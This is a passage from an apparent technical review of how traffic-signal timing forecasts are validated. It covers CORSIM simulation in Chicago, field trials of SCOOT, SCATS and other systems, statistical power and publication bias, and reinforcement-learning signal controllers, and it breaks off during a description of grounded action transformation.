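The table shows stopped time per stopped vehicle, in seconds. The changes from May to September are the figures Sacks and colleagues published. The last column is the absolute difference between the two changes.

| Link | CORSIM, September | Street, September | Change in CORSIM | Change on the street | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastbound Ohio at LaSalle, morning | 21.6 | 15.2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
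| Southbound LaSalle at Ohio, morning | 22.0 | 16.9 | −11 | −10 | 1 |
| Northbound LaSalle at Ontario, evening | 24.8 | 26.4 | −9 | −5 | 4 |
| Northbound Orleans to the freeway, evening | 51.9 | 31.4 | 13 | 15 | 2 |
| Northbound Orleans at Ontario, evening | 24.0 | 21.9 | 1 | −2 | 3 |

The two columns of changes appear to be switched. For eastbound Ohio, the study's more detailed tables show a rise of 3.0 seconds in CORSIM and a fall of 0.2 on the street, the reverse of the columns here. Southbound LaSalle is reversed in the same way. The other three links can't be checked because the study doesn't report May figures for the same evening hour. A switch wouldn't affect the differences, which average 13 ÷ 5 = 2.6 seconds.

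CORSIM forecast the changes in stop time much better than the stop times themselves. Its September stop times were off by an average of 7.1 seconds, mostly because its forecast for the link from Orleans Street to the freeway was 20.5 seconds too long. If the published change for that link uses this forecast, CORSIM must also have overstated the May stop time by about 20 seconds, so the two errors nearly cancelled out in the forecast change.

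The three large changes are hard to attribute to luck. A forecast of no change on every link would have been off by an average of 7 seconds. Of the 120 ways to pair the five forecasts with the five outcomes, only one gives a smaller total squared error than the correct pairing.

On the two links with small changes, CORSIM did no better than a forecast of no change. It missed by 3 seconds on both, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 3 and 2. It also predicted the wrong direction of change on northbound Orleans at Ontario. CORSIM's runs for that link have a standard deviation of 1.0 second. If real hours vary as much, two days under the same plan would differ by 2 seconds or more about one time in six. Sacks and colleagues reasonably count both links as unchanged.

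### Counting the vehicles that don't stop

The forecasts look worse when measured by stopped time per vehicle, which includes vehicles that pass through without stopping and is closer to what a city wants to reduce. This measure is stopped time per stopped vehicle multiplied by the share of vehicles that stop. The study reports both numbers for the two morning links, and the results are in seconds.

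| Link | Street, May | Street, September | CORSIM, May | CORSIM, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southbound LaSalle at Ohio | 13.9 | 8.8 | 9.7 | 6.6 |
| Eastbound Ohio at LaSalle | 8.6 | 5.6 | 6.5 | 8.2 |

CORSIM forecast that stopped time on Ohio Street would rise, but it fell. The share of vehicles stopping there rose from 35 to 38 percent in CORSIM but dropped from 56 to 37 percent on the street. The traffic-weighted average stopped time for the two links hardly changed in CORSIM, from 7.7 to 7.6 seconds, but fell from 10.6 to 6.7 seconds on the street. With only one morning under each plan, some of the improvement on the street could be ordinary variation between days.

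Sacks and colleagues also compared levels of service, the grades from A to F that the Highway Capacity Manual assigned according to stopped time per vehicle. The 2000 report says that CORSIM's grades matched the street's, but the Bureau of Transportation Statistics version says only that they were "for the most part, similar". Grades calculated from the September figures match on four of the five links. The exception is again Orleans to the freeway, with a C on the street and a D in CORSIM. Matching grades is a lenient test, since a C covers stopped times from 15 to 25 seconds per vehicle.

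### Known flaws and what a search would do with them

Sacks and colleagues traced several of the errors by comparing the video with CORSIM's animation. They singled out three flaws: the simulated drivers turned spillback into gridlock, chose lanes unrealistically and stopped too abruptly.

False gridlock makes some plans look worse than they are, so a search would tend to avoid them even if they worked well on the street. Berk and colleagues describe a related case from the nine-signal work, in which one supposedly optimal plan averaged 224 vehicle-hours of queueing over 100 runs because simulated drivers waited too long at a stop sign and the queue behind them spread. Real drivers tend to roll through when no police car is around. After the researchers corrected the simulated stop sign, the best plan averaged 122.5 vehicle-hours, with no spillback. The bypasses in the larger network create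 the opposite risk. If the model doesn't penalize blocking a turn, a search could favor plans that let queues build up there to save green time for other streets.

Lane choice is probably easier to exploit. Real traffic was spread much less evenly across lanes than simulated traffic. One reason, according to FHWA's *Case Study 5*, is that real drivers avoided lanes with buses, which stop often, while most simulated drivers followed the buses. Suppose 20 cars arrive per cycle on a two-lane approach, and the green is long enough to serve 10 cars in each lane. An even split clears, but if 14 cars choose the same lane, four are left behind. A search that relied on the even split could shorten the green to that length, and the forecast would show no harm. FHWA says the flaw mostly affected traffic between intersections, so the effect at the stop lines may have been small here.

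The evidence for the third flaw is mixed. Sacks and colleagues conclude that CORSIM stops too many vehicles, because real drivers often coast towards a queue and speed up again without stopping. But in their May and September tables, CORSIM had the larger share of stopped vehicles in 7 of the 14 comparisons, and the street had the larger share in the other 7. Elsewhere they attribute a shortfall in simulated stops to real drivers more often joining long queues and stopping briefly. These errors would most affect a search that minimised the number of stops, since CORSIM could be wrong in either direction.

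The researchers found another error only after the forecast. On the link from Orleans to the freeway, the September video showed drivers using about 20 seconds of green where the signal displayed 16. Entering 20 seconds in CORSIM cut the forecast from 51.9 to 40.8 seconds, still well above the measured 31.4. A search using the displayed green would have underestimated the link's capacity by about a fifth and might have given it green time that other streets needed more. The researchers could have narrowed the gap further by changing the link's length, but they thought such tuning could be misleading.

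### Is "flawed but effective" a fair verdict?

Sacks and colleagues conclude that CORSIM was effective but flawed, and that with careful calibration it will match field observations and predict performance well. The first conclusion is fair for large changes on these streets, but five links are too few to support the second.

Bayarri, Berger and colleagues (2003), in *Assessing Uncertainties in Traffic Simulation*, propose a stricter way to state such a claim:

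Probability(|reality − forecast| < δ) > α

Here δ is the largest error the user can tolerate and α is the level of assurance the user needs. Sacks and colleagues suggest that a difference of 5 seconds may be minor, and all five forecast changes were within 5 seconds of the measured ones. Even if the five links were an independent random sample, five successes out of five would only show, with 95 percent confidence, that the success rate is above 55 percent. They weren't, because the researchers chose links on busy corridors and some of the five share the same traffic.

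Demand also changed between the two days. Southbound LaSalle, which had the largest improvement, carried 13 percent less traffic in September than in May. The researchers reran CORSIM with 10 percent less traffic entering there, and stopped time per stopped vehicle rose only from 22.0 to 22.3 seconds. That suggests the signals caused the improvement, but the evidence comes from the simulator under test. A second day of measurements under each plan would have been more convincing.

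Laurence Rilett and Clifford Spiegelman, commenting in the Bureau of Transportation Statistics journal, compare the result to Babe Ruth pointing to the stands and then hitting a home run there. One success doesn't show how often the method would succeed, or whether less experienced engineers could repeat it. They also doubt that CORSIM's default driver settings would suit every city. Sacks and colleagues accept that validation needs more than one accurate forecast, but they think the method would transfer to other urban networks with few pedestrians.

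The statistician Max Morris, writing in the same journal, likens the study to an experiment that compares two treatments. The study compared the plans under only one set of traffic conditions for each period, so the effect might differ at other levels of demand. Morris suggests asking where a model can be trusted, rather than whether it is valid.

The study is also a very limited test of ranking, because it compared only two plans and did not measure the whole network under either. A search has to choose among hundreds of plans, many of which may differ by less than 2.6 seconds.

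### How uncertain were the inputs?

The forecast used a single set of traffic inputs and treated them as exact. In *Statistical Inverse Analysis for a Network Microsimulator*, Molina, Bayarri and Berger reanalysed the May data to find out how uncertain those inputs were. CORSIM needed 84 turning probabilities and 16 rates at which vehicles enter the network. Some of the observers' entry counts may have been wrong by as much as 50 percent, and the turning counts outside the video area covered only 10 to 20 minutes.

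Even an accurate count leaves some uncertainty about the turning probability. If 50 of 375 vehicles turn left, the best estimate is about 13 percent, but the true value could easily be anywhere from 10 to 17 percent. A Bayesian analysis represents this uncertainty as a probability distribution over possible values. It starts with a distribution based on few assumptions and uses the counts to narrow it.

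For the entry counts, Molina and colleagues also assumed that each observer had an unknown bias. A bias of 1.2 means that the observer counts 120 vehicles on average for every 100 that pass. The video counts help reveal these biases, because the number of vehicles entering an intersection must equal the number leaving it. If the observers upstream counted more vehicles than the cameras could account for, at least one of them must have overcounted.

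The calculation would have needed far too many CORSIM runs, each taking up to three minutes. Molina and colleagues therefore replaced CORSIM, for this step only, with a simple network in which vehicles pass through instantly. This network tracks how many vehicles go where but can't calculate delay. They then drew sets of plausible inputs from the results and ran CORSIM once with each set.

The reanalysis shows how tuning by hand can go wrong. Observers had counted 540 and 145 vehicles at two neighbouring entrances, more than the video allowed. The original researchers cut the 145 to 82 and left the 540 alone, which made the total look better. According to the Bayesian analysis, both observed counts were too high, but the cut to 82 was too large.

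Bayarri and colleagues compared three sets of 200 CORSIM runs. With fixed inputs, the forecasts of total queue time fell in a fairly narrow range. The range widened when they allowed for the uncertainty that remains even with accurate counts, and widened substantially again when they allowed for observer error. An engineer who looked only at the fixed-input runs would be too confident in the forecast.

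A comparison between two plans may be less uncertain than the forecast for either, because part of the error cancels out if an engineer runs both with the same 200 sets of inputs. Sacks and colleagues mention early results in which the spread of stop times might grow but CORSIM's general behaviour stayed the same. The reanalysis doesn't cover errors in the model itself, such as unrealistic lane choice. Bayarri and colleagues describe how the method could in principle include these errors, but they left doing so for a simulator like CORSIM to later work.

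### Other forecasts compared with outcomes

FHWA presented the Chicago study alongside four other cases in which agencies could compare forecasts for road projects with what happened. In Minneapolis, the model underestimated traffic flow because it exaggerated a bottleneck downstream. In Utah, a planning model's ratios of traffic to capacity were not accurate enough at peak times during roadworks. Only the Chicago case concerned signal timing.

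*Methods for Calibrating and Validating Stochastic Microsimulation Traffic Models* (2003) again uses CORSIM and the Chicago network, focusing on 12 central intersections, and proposes a step-by-step procedure for calibration and validation. Caltrans (2010), California's transportation department, planned to evaluate adaptive signal control in simulation and then test the most promising methods on the Pacific Coast Highway. A later Caltrans project installed optimised fixed-time plans at nine signals along five miles of that highway in Los Angeles and compared them with the existing adaptive system, using travel times and queue lengths measured on the road.

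## Field trials: before-and-after and on-off comparisons

A field trial compares two ways of running the same signals on the same streets. In a before-and-after trial, evaluators measure traffic, change the signals and measure again. In an on-off trial, they keep the new method installed and switch between it and the old one. Neither type needs a model of how drivers behave, but the results can still be wrong if the evaluators pick unusual days or leave out the people who lose time.

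### Choosing days, routes and vehicles

Surveys in Glasgow and Coventry by Britain's Transport and Road Research Laboratory show how much work a careful trial takes. *SCOOT* (Hunt, Robertson and colleagues, 1981) describes tests of the SCOOT adaptive system, which changes signal timings a few seconds at a time. The researchers ran each control method for about ten working days. In each of four periods of the day, four instrumented cars drove 16 fixed routes, which ran along the main roads and included important turns on and off them. Each route began at a different time on each day of the week. The researchers multiplied the average travel time on each street by its traffic flow to estimate the total time all vehicles spent in the network.

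The days under the two methods should be as alike as possible. Observers in the cars noted accidents and signal failures, and the researchers discarded extreme travel times that coincided with them. They also kept a week in reserve to replace periods spoiled by a procession or a widespread signal failure.

Traffic demand varies even between ordinary days, so Hunt and colleagues fitted two parallel lines relating speed to demand, one for each control method, and compared the methods at the same demand. In some periods, the fitted lines implied that busier days were no slower, so the researchers compared the plain averages instead. On Coventry's Foleshill Road, evening traffic was about 4 percent heavier under SCOOT, so the uncorrected saving of 8 percent is probably a little too low.

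A control road, where the signals stay the same, can reveal changes that affect the whole city. If travel time falls by 8 percent on the retimed road and by 5 percent on a similar road across town, the retiming accounts for only about 3 percentage points of the drop. The control road has to be far enough away that drivers don't switch between the two, or the new plan will affect both.

Measured travel time also depends on which part of a trip the instrument covers. In one field test, the Federal Highway Administration's *Measures of Effectiveness and Validation Guidance for Adaptive Signal Control Technologies* found that roadside readers gave consistently shorter travel times than GPS-equipped cars, probably because a reader detects a vehicle as soon as it comes within range, before it has waited in the last queue. Reader data would therefore make a plan that moved delay to that queue look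 better than it was.

FHWA says that many studies report only end-to-end travel times on the main road and leave out vehicles that turn on or off it. It is also useful to measure throughput, the number of vehicles served, since delay can fall simply because fewer people drive. FHWA lists a 2007 evaluation of two adaptive systems in Florida, OPAC on US 19 and RHODES on State Road 60, that measured throughput as well as stops, speed and delay.

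### How many runs, and how many days?

Small gains need far more data than large ones. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two control methods at the usual 95 percent confidence level, the number of runs needed under each method is roughly:

Runs = 15.7 × (variation between runs ÷ change to detect)²

Variation here means the standard deviation as a percentage of the average travel time. In *Adaptive Signal Control V*, Martin and Stevanovic (2008) give two realistic values from their study of Park City, Utah. They planned for 19.3 percent, a cautious figure for roads of that type, and measured about 12 percent on northbound weekday mornings before they switched on the adaptive system.

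| Variation between runs | Runs per method to detect a 5% change | Runs per method to detect a 20% change |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | About 90 | 6 |
| 19.3% | About 234 | 15 |

Martin and Stevanovic calculated that they needed 15 runs, but they used a formula for estimating one average to within 10 percent, which is easier than detecting a change between two averages. They made 44 to 65 weekday runs in each direction and period, enough to detect a change of about 6 or 7 percent if every run were independent.

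Runs on the same day aren't fully independent, because they share the weather, the roadworks and the level of demand. Suppose travel time varies by 12 percent between runs on the same day and by a further 4 percent between days. With 12 runs a day for five days under each method, the standard error of the difference is:

√(2 × (4² ÷ 5 + 12² ÷ 60)) = 3.3 percentage points

The smallest change the trial could then reliably detect would be about 9 percent. Sending out an unlimited number of cars on the same ten days would lower that only to about 7 percent, because more cars can't average out differences between days. Detecting a 5 percent change would take about 18 days under each method. Two days under each would in theory be enough to detect a 20 percent change, but two days provide very little information about how much days vary.

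Connected vehicles, which report their own positions, could make it much cheaper to collect data on the extra days. An engineer can gather their trajectories for months without hiring drivers, and they cover side streets that a survey car would rarely visit. The engineer still needs to compare similar days.

### Where false gains come from

A small fall in traffic can look like a successful retiming. In the earlier example, an approach has a capacity of 900 vehicles an hour and a flow of 810. If the flow drops by 5 percent, the standard delay formulas give a delay of 32.0 seconds per vehicle instead of 36.5, a 12 percent cut with no change to the signals. At a flow of 540, the same percentage drop cuts delay by only about 3 percent. Drift in traffic volume matters most on the congested roads that cities are most eager to retime.

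Season causes a similar problem. In Turin, evaluators measured the old fixed-time plan in September and October 1994 and an adaptive system called SPOT in June 1995. Fox, Balmforth and colleagues (1995), in *Report on Analysis of Field Trials*, found that flows had changed by less than 5 percent and assumed that this had no effect on travel times, because most intersections weren't oversaturated. That assumption is reasonable for the quiet intersections but doubtful for any close to capacity.

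An outdated "before" plan can produce a real saving that has little to do with the new technology. In Leicester, engineers replaced TRANSYT timings that were about six years old with new TRANSYT timings at 39 signals. Hunt and colleagues report that journey times fell by about 16 percent on ten routes, a saving that came from updating the plan. From this and two unpublished studies, they estimate that SCOOT's 12 percent cut in delay, measured against fresh plans, would grow to over 20 percent against plans three to five years old.

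Two American trials of SCATS fit this pattern. Martin and Stevanovic describe one in Gresham, Oregon, where SCATS cut weekday travel time by 16 percent compared with a three-year-old plan. In Cobb County, Georgia, neither SCATS nor the recently updated timings it was compared with were clearly better. The two places differ in other ways, so the age of the plan may not fully explain the different results.

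Delays on side streets can offset part of the time saved on the main road. In Turin, SPOT lengthened the cycle at most of the seven signals, and along most of the Corso Grosseto arterial the cycle rose from 90 to about 113 seconds. The published link totals for the first five intersections show that, in the morning peak, time spent on the arterial fell by 25 percent while time on the side streets rose by 49 percent. Total time still fell by 19 percent because the side streets carried much less traffic.

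The Turin evaluators calculated delay on the side streets from counts, signal timings and estimated saturation flows instead of timing cars, so their field result for the whole network is partly a model result. Their formula assumes evenly spaced arrivals, so it leaves out any extra delay from random bunching.

Pedestrians can lose time too, which a trial that measures only vehicles would miss. Fox and colleagues also evaluated control systems on Dewsbury Road in Leeds, where observers timed pedestrians at five sites. At one site, the average wait rose from 17.4 seconds to between 23.9 and 31.9 seconds under the four forms of adaptive control.

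### Switching on and off in Park City

A before-and-after trial can lose its baseline if the road network changes, as happened in Park City, Utah. Evaluators had already collected "before" data when the state's transportation department installed SCATS there in 2005. Before the system was ready for testing, the network gained two signals and a three-way intersection became a four-way one. A comparison with the old data would have mixed the effects of the new control method with those of the changed road network.

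The evaluators therefore returned in September 2007 and measured traffic for one week with SCATS off and the signals running stored plans, then one week with SCATS on. Kergaye, Stevanovic and Martin (2009), in *Comparison of Before–After Versus Off–On Adaptive Traffic Control Evaluations*, examined whether the "off" data could replace the "before" data. SCATS was measurably better than the "off" condition on travel time and stops, and better overall on stopped delay. The conclusion was less clear when SCATS was compared with the data from two years earlier.

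The "before" and "off" data were consistent 62.5 percent of the time. Kergaye and colleagues take this as support for using "off" data, since those data represent the old type of control on the new network. In more than a third of cases, though, the choice of baseline could change the result. The figure can't show which baseline is more accurate, but the argument for the "off" data is strong because only they come from the same roads and nearly the same dates as the "on" data.

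| Weekday travel time (seconds) | SCATS off | SCATS on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning, northbound | 907 | 839 | −7.5% |
| Morning, southbound | 896 | 826 | −7.8% |
| Evening, northbound | 888 | 854 | −3.8% (not significant) |
| Evening, southbound | 951 | 913 | −4.1% |

Weekend travel times fell by 1.9 percent, which was not statistically significant. Observers at the intersections found that stopped delay fell by about 2 seconds for through traffic on both main and side roads, and rose by about 1 second for left turns from side roads. Martin and Stevanovic suspect that SCATS did better in the morning because the stored morning plans suited current traffic less well than the evening ones. If so, part of the morning gain came from comparing SCATS with a weak plan.

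The Park City trial switched only once. If something else made the second week quieter, its effect can't be separated from that of SCATS, even with 500 or so runs. The trial is good evidence for measuring both methods on the same network, but it doesn't demonstrate the benefit of repeated switching, which is instead supported by simple arithmetic.

Suppose travel time is falling by 1 percent a week because schools are closing for the summer, and the new method has no effect. Four weeks with the method off followed by four weeks with it on would show a false gain of 4 percent. Alternating every week would reduce the false gain to 1 percent. The order off, on, on, off would remove it, since the off weeks and the on weeks would have the same average date. Repeated switching also shows how much the difference varies from one pair of weeks to the next, which a single switch can't show.

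Signals take a few cycles to settle after each switch between plans, so evaluators should leave those minutes out. Drivers may also take weeks to notice that a road has become faster and move to it, and a trial that switches every few days would miss that shift. A sensible design might use short alternating periods to measure the effect of the signals, then a longer period to see whether the gain lasts. Staff also have to maintain the "off" plan properly. In Park City, five technicians looked after the conventional timings, which makes that trial a fairer comparison than most.

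### What trials on the street have found

The early Glasgow experiment came closest to directly testing model-tuned plans. Hillier (1967), in *The Glasgow experiment schemes and equipment*, describes a computer that linked 80 signals in a square mile of the city centre so that researchers could compare control methods using instrumented cars. *Glasgow traffic control experiment* covers the tests of two programs, SIGOP and TRANSYT. According to Hunt and colleagues, TRANSYT's plans raised average journey speeds by about 16 percent, which is equivalent to cutting travel time by 14 percent. The previous timings came partly from engineers' hand-drawn diagrams, so the result shows that tuning in a simple model beat manual methods on real streets, but not that the model predicted the size of the gain.

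Those TRANSYT plans later became the standard for judging adaptive control. In 1979, researchers compared SCOOT with fresh TRANSYT plans at 40 signals in Glasgow, then did the same in two areas of Coventry. SCOOT cut travel time by about 6 percent in Glasgow and 5.5 percent in Coventry's Foleshill Road area, although neither area had a significant gain in the morning peak. In Spon End, the other Coventry area, travel time did not differ significantly at any time of day.

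Travel time fell by similar percentages in Glasgow and on Foleshill Road, but Hunt and colleagues estimate that delay fell by 12 percent in Glasgow and 27 percent on Foleshill Road, where signals are farther apart and cars spend more of each trip moving freely. A percentage change in travel time from one trial therefore can't be compared directly with a percentage change in delay from another.

An evaluation in Washington, D.C., sponsored by the Federal Highway Administration in 1974 and 1975, tested whether more elaborate computation would improve signal control. Researchers used the city's detectors and survey cars to compare five ways of running its computerised signals. *Evaluation of UTCS (Urban Traffic Control Systems) Control Strategies* then compared the most effective of these first-generation methods with second- and third-generation ones. The evaluators recommended the traffic-responsive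 first-generation method for primary consideration because it worked well and cost the least to apply.

*TRAVOLUTION* (Braun, Busch and colleagues, 2009) describes a system that used an evolutionary algorithm to control 46 live signals in Ingolstadt, Germany. Every five minutes, the system estimated current traffic from detectors, used a model to score candidate sets of plans by total weighted waiting time, and sent the best set to the signals. Local controllers then adjusted the green times every second. The evolutionary search, called GALOP, replaced a hill-climbing search, which changes the settings one after another and stops when no small change helps.

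In one example with identical simulated traffic, hill climbing stopped after scoring 2,404 plans. GALOP's score, where lower is better, was only 2 percent lower after a similar number of plans, but 23 percent lower after about 10,000. The street trial tested plans from each search for two days, three weeks apart. GALOP had the lower average delay on all six survey routes. On one route, the average was 99 seconds under GALOP and 119 under hill climbing.

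This is a rare street test of whether a model ranks two optimisers correctly, and the one that ranked higher in the model also did better on the street. The evidence is still thin because cars on all six routes shared the same few days. Six wins out of six are therefore much less convincing than wins in six separate trials would be. The example shows how the searches differ on one traffic pattern and isn't a forecast for the days of the trial.

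The comparison with Ingolstadt's old control is weaker, because the "before" data came from two days in June 2006, almost two years earlier. Margreiter, Krause and colleagues report in *Evaluation of Environmental Impacts of Adaptive Network Signal Controls* that travel times on the six routes fell by between 1.4 and 14.6 percent, and their combined travel time by 7.4 percent. Stops fell by 10 to 32 percent.

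| Trial | Signals | Design and baseline | Change in travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasgow, TRANSYT | 80 | Earlier timings, partly drawn up by hand | −14% |
| Leicester, new TRANSYT plans | 39 | Before-and-after, six-year-old plans | −16% |
| Glasgow, SCOOT | 40 | About ten days each, fresh TRANSYT plans | −6% |
| Coventry, Foleshill Road, SCOOT | 9 | About ten days each, fresh TRANSYT plans | −5.5% |
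| Coventry, Spon End, SCOOT | 13 | About ten days each, fresh TRANSYT plans | No significant change |
| Park City, SCATS | 14 | One week off, one week on, maintained plans | −7.6% mornings, −3.9% evenings |
| Ingolstadt, GALOP | 46 | Before-and-after, two days each, 2006 control | −7.4% on six routes |

The two largest savings came from replacing old or hand-drawn timings. Where the baseline timings were recent or well maintained, the average saving ranged from zero to about 8 percent. Few of these trials could have detected the differences of 2 or 3 percent that separate good plans in several of the simulation studies.

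### Forecasts beside measurements

Most of these trials compared one control method with another, rather than a forecast with its outcome. The European project PRIMAVERA did both. Its researchers chose control strategies in simulation, then tested them on a 3-kilometre stretch of Dewsbury Road in Leeds and at the seven signals in Turin. The Leeds forecasts were for adding features, such as bus priority and signs that warned speeding drivers, to two adaptive systems, SPOT and SCOOT. The Turin forecasts were for replacing the fixed-time plan. The figures below are for the morning peak.

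| Change to the signals | Measure | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds, additions to SPOT | Travel time | −4.2% | +0.1% |
| Leeds, additions to SCOOT | Travel time | +1.7% | +3.7% |
| Turin, SPOT in place of a fixed-time plan | Travel time | −9% | −10.6% |
| Turin, SPOT in place of a fixed-time plan | Bus journey time | −5% | −4% |
| Turin, SPOT in place of a fixed-time plan | Stops | −7% | −35% |

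These five pairs of numbers cover only three changes to the signals, all from one project. The earlier Chicago test adds forecasts for five links. For travel time, the PRIMAVERA simulations were too optimistic twice and too pessimistic once, by 1.6 percentage points on average. That fits the theory that a simulator overstates the performance of strategies chosen in it, but three cases are far too few to confirm it.

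The forecasts for individual stretches of road in Leeds were poor. For SPOT, the simulation got the direction of change right on 14 of 27 stretches, about what chance would give. The correlation between forecast and measured changes was 0.08 for SPOT and 0.21 for SCOOT. Fox and colleagues say that forecasts and measurements rarely agreed. The reasonable match for SCOOT across the whole network therefore came from large errors that partly cancelled out, and an engineer couldn't have used the simulation to find the streets that would get worse.

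Some of the disagreement comes from measurement noise. Survey cars recorded travel times on six days with the new features and three days without them. If travel times vary by 4 percent from day to day, the measured change has a standard error of at least 2.8 percentage points, so the 4.3-point miss for SPOT could be partly chance. Measurements for a single stretch of road would be noisier.

The researchers also changed the SCOOT system after simulating it. In the simulation, limiting the whole area to an 88-second cycle had delayed cars, so they split the area in two and lifted the limit in one part. This was a good use of the simulator, but the forecast and the street result were therefore for different systems.

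Turin's close agreement on travel time should also be read with some caution. Between the two surveys, the city narrowed one link from four lanes to three, and it became so congested that the evaluators left it out. They also calculated the side-street delays, as described above. The street and simulated figures for stops differ much more, partly because the street figure covers only the arterial and the simulated one covers the whole network. The simulated count also depended heavily on the speed below which a vehicle counted as stopped.

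Cost helps explain why such pairs are scarce. ITS International's *TfL expands SCOOT adaptive traffic management* reports an estimate that modelling costs about 15 percent as much as a street trial. A city that has already paid for the model may see little reason to spend several times as much on a trial, especially if the results could embarrass the people who approved the plan.

### Who evaluates, and what gets published

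Even if every trial is honest, selective publication can exaggerate the gains in the same way that the optimiser's curse does when choosing timing plans. Suppose many cities try a method that really saves 2 percent, and each trial has the standard error of 3.3 percentage points calculated earlier. Only about 9 percent of the trials would show a statistically significant saving, and the average saving in those trials would be about 8 percent. If cities published only the significant results, the published average would be about four times the real saving.

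Nobody can measure how many signal trials have gone unpublished, but the published record gives some reason to suspect that weaker results are missing. Martin and Stevanovic put the improvements found in North American trials of adaptive systems at 5 to 45 percent, and say that newer and more rigorous studies seem to find smaller benefits than the first ones did. They suggest that this may be because conventional signals have become more responsive, and both explanations could be true.

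Companies that sell control systems have an interest in good results. Employees of GEVAS software, which developed Ingolstadt's control system into a product, were among Braun's co-authors on the trial report. They stated plainly that measurements on six routes did not show the effect on all road users in the network. The company's managing director was less careful, saying in PresseBox's *Trend-setting concepts for traffic infrastructure* that the partners had wanted to prove that evolutionary software "can significantly improve traffic quality for an entire city", and that they had succeeded.

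Headline results from road agencies can also be hard to judge. The US Department of Transportation's *Adaptive signal control systems installed on two corridors in Colorado* (2014) reports weekday travel time improvements of 6 to 9 percent from before-and-after data. That is plausible given the other trials, but a reader needs to know how old the previous plans were and what happened on the side streets. Some agencies commission outside evaluations, as Florida's transportation department (FDOT) did when it sponsored an independent comparison with the adaptive system InSync off and on at 14 signals near Jacksonville.

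A before-and-after comparison may rely on simulation rather than street measurements. In *Application of Advanced Simulation Tools for Optimizing Signal Timing*, Zhou, Xue and Xu (2021) report that a before-and-after comparison showed a 20 percent cut in delay for through traffic at 14 signals in Montgomery, Alabama. In the abstract, they attribute the benefits to engineering analysis and simulation, so the figure is safer to treat as a forecast unless field data confirm it.

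A city could avoid many of these problems by publishing the forecast, the survey routes and the rules for discarding data before it switches on the new plan. It would then have to report the result, whether good or bad. Those results would also build up the record needed to adjust forecasts as Smith and Winkler propose.

### Fine-tuning after installation

Many traffic engineers would say that a simulator doesn't need to be very accurate and only has to provide a good starting point, because technicians always adjust a new plan after installing it. They watch the traffic, lengthen a green where a queue fails to clear, and shift an offset where cars arrive too early. Zhou and colleagues treated adjusting offsets in the field as a normal step of the Montgomery project, and engineers in Glasgow made minor changes to some of the TRANSYT plans after checking them on the street.

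At Spon End in Coventry, SCOOT reduced delay in much of the area, but increases at two junctions cancelled out the gain. At the first, SCOOT ran a separate right-turn stage in every cycle, though traffic needed it only in the morning peak. At the second, it used one long cycle where the old plan had used two short ones, so each pedestrian who pressed the button held up a major stream of traffic for longer.

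Engineers changed these settings and corrected some of the saturation flows in SCOOT's model. Number-plate surveys then showed that journey times through the first junction were only 2 percent longer than under the old control, down from 15 percent longer before the changes. At the second junction, journey times in the evening peak went from 11 percent longer than under the old control to 3 percent shorter. Hunt and colleagues estimate that with these changes SCOOT would have cut delay in the whole area by about 5 percent, though the estimate isn't statistically significant.

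This supports the engineers' case, since a few days of observation found errors that remained after the initial setup. But the entire estimated 5 percent depends on the fine-tuning, and Hunt and colleagues credit it to attention to traffic engineering rather than to any change in SCOOT's method. The old plan might also have improved if someone had spent the same time on it.

Fine-tuning also works better on errors that a technician can see, such as a queue blocking a turning lane. A technician can't see that a different cycle length for all 14 signals would have saved another 3 percent. Changing one signal's offset can also disrupt its neighbours, so local repairs may gradually undo the coordination that the optimiser found. If the simulator ranked two region-wide plans in the wrong order in Montgomery, Leicester or Park City, the error would not be visible on the street.

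To separate the effect of the simulator-produced plan from that of fine-tuning, evaluators would have to measure both the old and new plans before and after equally careful fine-tuning. A trial able to detect 5 percent differences would need about 18 days for each of these four conditions, or more than 14 working weeks in total. Researchers would need such a trial to claim that the simulator or the evolutionary algorithm caused the improvement, but a city that only wants shorter queues can reasonably skip it and keep whichever plan works after tuning.

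## Signal controllers trained by reinforcement learning

A technician can adjust a timing plan that works badly on the street by lengthening a green or shifting an offset, but a controller trained by reinforcement learning has no such settings. It uses a policy, usually a neural network, that takes current traffic as input every few seconds and selects which movements get the next green. To train the network, researchers test different actions in a simulator, score the results with a reward such as the negative of total delay, and change the network's weights to make well-scored actions more likely. This can take thousands of simulated hours.

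Simulated gains are often large. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) reports 46.3 percent less delay than fixed-time control and 34.4 percent less than vehicle-actuated control, averaged over five random seeds. It reports the same two percentages for queue length, so the two measures are probably not independent. Much less evidence comes from real roads, and the gains there are harder to determine.

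### What changes when the simulator produces a policy

A policy has far more freedom than a timing plan to fit its simulator's errors. The evolutionary search in Chicago chose 22 numbers for nine signals. Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, train a policy for a single intersection using a network with hidden layers of 64, 128 and 256 units, which gives about 45,000 adjustable weights. A fixed-time plan also runs the same greens in all traffic conditions, while a policy can learn to exploit a simulator flaw only when doing so increases its reward.

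Start-up time is a possible example. *Sim2Real Transfer for Traffic Signal Control*, by Da, Mei and colleagues, lists default settings for the simulators SUMO and CityFlow in which drivers move off without delay when the light turns green. If real queues lose two seconds at each green, a policy that gives 15-second greens loses 13 percent of its green time, and one that gives 30-second greens loses 7 percent. The simulator omits this loss, so training favours quick switching more than it should.

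Learned policies also tend to need more detailed detector data. An ordinary actuated signal mainly needs to detect whether a vehicle is present, but Kwesiga and colleagues' policy needs the number of vehicles in every lane. SUMO supplies that number exactly. On the street, it would have to come from cameras or connected vehicles. If a camera detects only the first ten cars in a queue, the policy receives the same count for queues of 10 and 25.

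*Robust Single-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Regional Traffic Signal Control Under Demand Fluctuations* (2025) trains and tests a controller on queue lengths calculated from the simulator's vehicle positions. It argues that this should barely affect the results, because engineers can already estimate real queues reliably from a sample of tracked vehicles. That may be true of a typical estimate, but a test with perfect queue lengths can't show what the controller does when an estimate is badly wrong.

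A wrong reading can also lead to traffic conditions that were absent from the policy's training. If the reading leaves out part of a queue, the policy gives that approach too little green. The queue then grows, and after a few cycles the pattern of queues may be unlike anything in the simulator. The network will still choose an action, but it may be a poor one. A fixed-time plan would at least keep serving every approach once per cycle.

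### Grounded action transformation

Grounded action transformation, a method from robotics, makes a simulator respond more like the real system without changing the simulator's code. Da and colleagues applied it to traffic signals. It has three steps:

1. Run a policy on the real system and record what happens. Use the recordings to train a forward model, which predicts the next traffic state from the current state and the chosen action.
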